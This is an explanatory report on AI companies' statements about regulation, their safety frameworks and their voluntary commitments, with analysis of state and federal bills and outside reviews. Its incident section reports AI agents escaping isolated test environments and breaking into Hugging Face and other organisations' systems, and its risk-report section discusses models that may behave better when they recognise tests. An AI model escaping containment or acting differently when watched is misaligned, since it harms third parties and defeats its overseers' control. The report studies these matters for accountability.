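# How AI companies state their positions on regulation and voluntary safety commitments

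## The companies, their statements and the rules in question

Companies that develop advanced AI regularly publish statements on how governments should regulate them and what they will do voluntarily. Most statements concern frontier models and catastrophic risk. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for example from AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Other statements concern content moderation, which means removing, labelling or restricting what users post or what a chatbot produces.

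A company's position on regulation needs a date beside it, because the politics around these statements has changed direction twice since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Governments also met in Britain that year for a summit on AI safety. From January 2025 the second Trump administration turned federal policy towards deregulation and opposed state laws on AI. Then in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider government review of models before release.

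### The companies

The six companies that matter most here differ in what they sell, whether they run social platforms and whether they release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, keeps their weights closed and runs no social platform. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its GPT models. It keeps the weights of its flagship models closed but has released those of some smaller models. Google earns most of its money from advertising, sells cloud computing and its Gemini models, releases the weights of a smaller family called Gemma, and owns YouTube. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram and has released the weights of its Llama models. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, including access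 to OpenAI's models, has released the weights of its small Phi models, and owns LinkedIn. xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok, has released the weights of older versions, and runs the social network X.

These differences affect what each company stands to lose from a given rule. A company that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a rule requiring companies to be able to shut down their models is far harder for it to meet than for a company that runs every copy on its own servers. Content rules most affect the four companies that own platforms, though chatbot makers face them too.

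### The kinds of statement and their legal weight

US law mostly punishes false statements of fact and rarely punishes opinions or forecasts, which make up much of what companies publish about regulation. For example, a company can wrongly predict that a bill would drive developers out of California without facing any legal consequence.

In an executive essay, a chief executive sets out a view of AI's future. The essay puts the author's reputation at stake but does not bind the company or its board. A policy paper gives the company's institutional view, though the company can legally lobby against it later. Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework is one example. CSIS notes that Anthropic offered it as a recommendation to federal, state or international legislators.

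Statements to government carry somewhat more legal risk. Companies answer public consultations, and knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a federal agency is a crime, though most replies consist of recommendations. Executives also testify before Congress. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury, and one who lies to a committee's investigation without an oath can still face charges. The speaker is liable, as is any company that took part in the deception.

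A company can register a position on a California bill by writing to the legislative committee, whose staff list supporters and opponents in their analysis. It can also take a conditional position between support and opposition. On the state's SB 1047, Anthropic at one stage chose "support if amended" and Google chose "oppose unless amended". Neither position supports the bill as written, and both allow the company to change its position once the text changes. Federal lobbying reports are less informative because they disclose what a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but need not disclose which side it took.

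A position is even harder to attribute to a particular company when it appears in a trade-group letter, because the association signs the letter and no member has to defend it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta among others, wrote a letter opposing New York's RAISE Act. An outsider cannot tell from the letter which of those companies wanted to oppose the act.

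A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires and no regulator enforces. The clearest example is a signed pledge. Twenty AI companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the Seoul summit of May 2024. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that more recent promises of transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That accurately describes the promises' legal force, but only the companies' conduct can show whether they keep them anyway.

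Companies make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They also publish a system card with each major model, which reports the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a company takes some legal risk if it falsely reports a test it has already run. A promise about future conduct is harder to challenge because the company can rewrite its framework before it would have to break the promise.

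California has narrowed that gap by making safety frameworks, which began as voluntary commitments, partly a legal obligation for the largest developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons.

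Companies face the heaviest consequences for what they say in securities filings. If a registration statement for a share sale contains an untrue statement of material fact, or leaves out a fact that investors needed, those investors can sue the company, its directors and the officers who signed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case. Companies therefore have an incentive to disclose too many risks, since omitting a risk creates liability and overstating one seldom does. This makes filings a useful check on blog posts and speeches, where companies often have an incentive to play down risks.

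Besides legal weight, a costly signal can be a reason to believe a statement. A costly signal is an act that supports a stated position and would seriously disadvantage someone who did not hold it. Endorsing a bill that would impose real duties on the endorser can be a costly signal if the bill has a chance of passing. Signing a pledge with no deadline and no enforcer barely counts as one.

### From self-regulation to approval before release

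Under self-regulation, the lightest option, companies write their own frameworks, and nobody outside can compel them to do more. Transparency duties require a company to publish its framework and report serious incidents, but leave most of the framework's content to the company. An independent audit is stricter, because an outside body checks whether the company's models or procedures meet a stated standard. How much stricter depends on who writes the standard. An auditor who can only check whether a company followed its own framework will pass a company that follows a weak one, which is why ARI and its co-signatories asked for both mandatory audits and standards set by government. A stricter rule would let officials block a dangerous model, and the strictest would bar companies from releasing any frontier model until a regulator has approved it.

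Current federal practice is hard to place on this range. A June 2026 executive order set up what *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But CSIS reports that on 12 June the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration already does. It also reports that a White House body called the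 SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The system is voluntary on paper but has come close to licensing in practice, and no statute sets out what a model must do to pass.

How much a rule matters depends partly on its scope. Lawmakers usually set a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies. They often add a test of the developer's revenue or spending to make the regulation proportionate, meaning that its burden matches the size of the risk or of the company. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a rule covers. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ covered about six times as many models as one with a threshold of 10²⁶. These counts rest on estimates,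 because companies seldom publish how much computation they used.

The other choice is whether a federal bill adds to state laws or overrides them (preemption). A weak bill that overrode strong state laws would leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

| Law or bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Strictest element |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code open to voluntary signature | Risk assessment and mitigation for the largest models |
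| California SB 1047 | Dead: the governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Ability to shut a model down fully |
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Published framework that the developer must follow |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since 2026 | Mandatory outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in the House on 23 July; not passed | Independent audits and an emergency power |
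| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Before the House; not passed | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December; not passed | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

### The European and state laws

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ operations have light duties on technical documentation and copyright. Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller ones that the European AI Office designates, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice gives the details for companies that choose to sign it. For instance, signatories agree to bring in outside evaluators unless the model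 is similar to one already judged safe enough or they can't find a suitable expert. A company that declines to sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. The European rules also cover a wider range of harms than the American ones, including violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and it also placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because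 smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

SB 53, also sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. It sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at roughly 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

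New York's RAISE Act was also cut back before its text was final. The legislature's June 2025 version had its own cost thresholds, and earlier drafts included mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protections. The final text, settled after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, has none of these, and its scope matches California's. It kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life.

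Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two states' laws in most respects, but it makes the outside audit compulsory and also places duties on the auditors. The American Enterprise Institute study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three states as having enacted oversight of frontier AI.

The state laws that survived are the ones closest to what large developers already did. One explanation is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Two states removed audits after industry opposition, which fits this explanation. CSIS prefers the explanation that rules and company practice evolved together, because the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in nearly every negotiation from 2023 to 2025. Both explanations can be true, since companies can give lawmakers workable ideas and also keep costly ones out, although the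 Illinois audit shows that they do not always succeed in blocking costly rules.

### The federal bills

Two different bills share the name FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward the first on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Their bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override state law, though less broadly than the Great American AI Act. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the override covered three specific functions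 and left states free to regulate how companies deploy AI.

The July bill then stalled. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In late August, one House Democrat was pressing for new language on containing models and for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

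Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on, although Trahan says they are still talking. Like the two other current proposals, the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

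Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed by early December. In the announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law and said it would carry civil penalties. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is also the first of these bills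 to address pacing, which means deliberately slowing or pausing the development or release of more capable models. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these federal proposals is binding yet. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

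## How companies describe their own safety practices

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September.

### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

In a safety framework, a company identifies an ability that could help cause a catastrophe and sets a threshold for how capable a model would have to be before ordinary safeguards were no longer enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace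 the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Staff then test the model, and they have to try as hard to draw out the dangerous ability as a determined attacker would, because a poor result may only mean that they prompted it badly. Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It now asks staff to argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic says it made this change because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair reason, but the change leaves outsiders without a fixed pass mark to compare results with.

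If the model has crossed the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, to guard against weapon makers with basic training. It also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model's weights more closely against theft. Finally, the company decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors.

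Companies report the results mainly in system cards. Meta published a similar Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). A system card covers a single model, so it gives little idea of the total risk from a company's models. A company can also use a model internally for months before publishing a card. Since February 2026, Anthropic has tried to fill these gaps with risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. They cover all its released models, as well as any internal model whose risks from automated research or misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) are significantly greater than those of earlier models. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It can redact passages, but it must disclose each redaction and show the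 full text to at least 200 employees.

### Where the wording leaves discretion

All five companies' frameworks follow roughly these steps, though they group the dangers differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas, including biology and chemistry. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers what the company calls severe risks from high-impact capabilities. xAI (2026) sorts its models' behaviour into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving the user, and abilities that can help or harm, such as hacking.

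The frameworks differ more in how firmly they bind the company. OpenAI explained its standard for safeguards in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind describes the role of outside experts on its website. xAI's most revealing phrase is in the August 2025 version of its framework (xAI, 2025), which it has since replaced.

| Company | Conditional wording | What the company decides for itself |
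|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On its standards for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Whether to meet those standards if rivals do not |
| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | How much risk may remain |
| Google DeepMind | Involve external parties "where required or appropriate" | When outsiders take part |
| Meta | The framework "currently focuses on" three areas | Which catastrophic risks count |
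| xAI (2025 version) | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Whether to use them at all |

xAI's wording was the weakest, because the company could have ignored every procedure in the document without breaking a promise. OpenAI's is firmer because it requires safeguards, but only OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on a discussion forum, argues that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to anyone outside.

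Some discretion is hard to avoid. Anthropic used to list the exact controls that each future level of capability would require, but found the lists too rigid for technology that didn't exist yet. Other dangerous industries face the same difficulty and still give outsiders a say, which is why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes its 65 criteria partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

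OpenAI and Anthropic now also keep separate documents for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework, its voluntary document, "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework may not cover a stricter promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

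A company's regulatory documents can also cover risks that its voluntary policy leaves out. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and manipulation from its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2025), it would instead address them through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring. A year later OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation because the EU's Code requires signatories to assess that risk.

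### How earlier promises changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a commitment, first made in 2023, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, no longer makes that commitment unconditionally. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

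Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace of development and would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

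The argument depends on what rivals would do during a pause. If they carried on as before, Anthropic would lose influence and the public would gain little. But a pause by a leading company might also persuade rivals or governments that the danger was real, and a company that has given up its promise in advance is less likely to find out whether it would. Anthropic's policy gives no evidence for expecting one response over the other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the change in October, Anthropic's chief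 executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary flexibility.

Anthropic still makes some firm promises, but they depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. It will also try to copy any markedly better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at reasonable cost, though it won't necessarily delay development while it does so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these conditions holds.

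Ten months earlier, OpenAI's April 2025 framework had allowed the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To lower them, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has really changed the situation, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of these conditions, but an outsider could at least check whether it had made the announcement.

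Fortune contrasted the new framework with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk". This slightly overstates the change, because the older rule applied to the risk left after safeguards and so already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model if its safeguards worked well enough. The clause about rivals was the larger change.

Both companies reason that one developer's caution achieves less when others are careless, but their policies have different defaults. OpenAI's standard applies unless the company invokes an exception, which it must announce publicly. Anthropic's strictest standard applies only once the company concludes that a condition holds, so until then it can proceed below that standard without announcing an exception. Anthropic's current policy is looser on this point, although the company promises far more detailed reporting.

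Anthropic had loosened narrower commitments before. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" security standard, it removed the requirement that the standard stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders were more likely to misuse one by getting around its safeguards. Each reason is plausible on its own, but plausible reasons for relaxing a standard are easier to find when the standard is about to constrain the company.

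Other revisions have strengthened companies' safety frameworks. In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security standard against misuse to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and Meta widened the range of risks in its framework.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare two versions of a company's safety framework, check whether a risk report came out on time and count the redactions. But published material alone does not show whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, how fast its internal research is moving or how many incidents it has left out. On those questions, the public depends on what the company shows to evaluators, investors and investigators.

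In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic put the most effort into misalignment. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It expected little harm from the misalignment it already knew about, and thought it very unlikely that a model was severely misaligned throughout without anyone having noticed. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, Anthropic thought safeguards would probably stop it in most of the cases considered. Based on these claims, it rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better during them.

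In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

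METR accepted the conclusion but trusted only part of the argument for it, and that part will weaken as models improve. A company that described the review only as agreement that its models are safe would leave out why METR agreed.

The review also shows that redaction can change a reader's judgment. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

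METR had already criticized the February edition in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluding that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research. The Japanese press reported that in mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

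Even with better access, outsiders could not settle every question about safety. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies seldom make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. An auditor who saw every document could confirm that Anthropic followed its procedures and still not know whether its models were safe.

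### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The limits of outside checking are clearest on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic treats this speedup as a danger in itself because it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner than anyone had prepared for. The company would meet its policy's threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automation.

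Doubling here means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, they would make two such gains in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since progress also depends on things like computing power.

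On 10 November, in an amended registration statement for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this, but investors and the public have to take the forecast on trust because the evidence is internal.

METR had published its own findings five days earlier. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. A companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but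 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These findings do not show that the filing was wrong, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. The threshold also uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress seen without much help from AI. Still, the findings make it harder to treat the acceleration as only an expectation.

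Outside readers cannot resolve the difference, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up rival developers. That is both a safety reason and a commercial one, and the two are difficult to tell apart. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

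The statement has the legal weight of a securities filing, but a warning about runaway progress also advertises the company to investors, who may pay more for its shares if they think its research is speeding up. The warning is therefore weaker evidence of candour than an admission that could only lower the share price.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports with outside review. The policy's general rule requires a full external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The filing rests on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model counts. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in April and July.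 The July change clarified that AI tools do not count if they only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

### Agent incidents and the California lawsuit

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that experimental models had got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity tests. The models had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

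Outsiders could check some of this account because the attack, unlike incidents that stay inside a company's own systems, had a victim outside the company. OpenAI maintained that the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement could easily have wrongly concluded that no customer data was affected at either company.

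California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, and of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

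OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a process for disclosing further cases. It also objected to being singled out over a problem that it said "every major AI lab" had found. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reported this objection.

Anthropic's disclosures partly support that defence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic also noted that it is standard to run such tests without the safeguards used in released models. Bonta's complaint cites the same practice at OpenAI as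 evidence of recklessness. If the courts agree, other companies may also be at risk.

The defence does not answer the charge about disclosure. Anthropic explained how it had searched, so readers can judge how much it might have missed. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that staff later found while preparing records for METR. That set included the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic was still relying on its own model to check its models' records. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident.

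Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's 80 are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to outside systems, whereas California's figure covers any loss of control over agents in testing. The gap between 80 and 27 is more informative, because both numbers concern OpenAI. It could still reflect a reasonable decision to leave out trivial cases, but nobody can tell without seeing the omitted cases.

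Anthropic also had to walk back its interpretation of its own incidents. It had told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Readers can verify that a test environment was faulty far more easily than why a model acted as it did, and Anthropic conflated the two in its letter. Both companies have since reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but outsiders cannot yet confirm this either.

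California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state's request for binding orders to change OpenAI's practices is a greater threat to the company. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the state could ask a judge to make OpenAI produce records of the incidents it has not published.

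## What companies have promised voluntarily

Companies also make safety promises together, usually at a government-hosted event. The three most important joint pledges are the commitments the Biden White House secured in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. No company can change the wording of a joint pledge alone, though each can rewrite its own safety framework at any time.

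### What makes a promise testable

A promise is fully testable if it has five features. It names a specific act, so that people can agree on whether the company has done it. It sets a date, or an event such as a model's release that triggers the duty. Keeping the promise produces public evidence. Someone outside the company has the right to check whatever stays private, and the company faces a consequence if it breaks the promise. A promise to "invest in safety" has none of these features. A promise would have all five if it required the company to publish its test results within 30 days of each release, let an outside auditor see the raw data, and withdraw the model if the auditor found a breach.

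Some features of a promise can partly make up for others. Journalists and researchers can check a published report without being appointed to do so. But if the promise doesn't name a specific act, even an auditor with full access cannot tell whether the company kept it. A promise can also be easy to test but worth very little, such as a promise to hold a meeting.

### The eight White House commitments of 2023

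The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full the eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September. xAI was in neither group.

Companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering the safety tests they had run, the model's limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. This is the most testable commitment because anyone can check whether a report exists and covers these topics. However, the companies did not say how soon after a model's release they would publish the report, and they could withhold findings on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

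They also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to their existing programmes for reporting software bugs. This promise is also easy to check, though a company could meet it by offering a very small prize.

The commitment to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find what harm it can do, is more detailed but harder to verify. Testers inside and outside the company had to give significant attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. The companies did not specify any test result that would stop a release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that the companies had not explained how test results would affect release decisions. It was also unclear whether outside experts would test the final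 version or an earlier one.

Companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely. These security measures are specific, but they happen out of public view, and no outsider gained a right to inspect them. The commitment covers only theft and accidental release. Ee and O’Brien point out that the companies left open how to decide when to release weights deliberately, and Meta disagreed with most of the others on that question.

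The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its labelling method, so each company in effect sets its own starting date. The commitment also excludes text and any content that people can readily tell is artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

Companies also agreed to "work toward" sharing information about risks, and to set up or join a forum to do so. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Outsiders can easily verify that a company has joined, but it is much harder for them to judge how much useful information the members share. The last two commitments, to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, are so general that almost any AI company could claim to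 have kept them.

The scope of the pledge is also ambiguous. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover nearly every leading model released since, but if the frontier moves with each release, they don't cover a new model that is only the second best.

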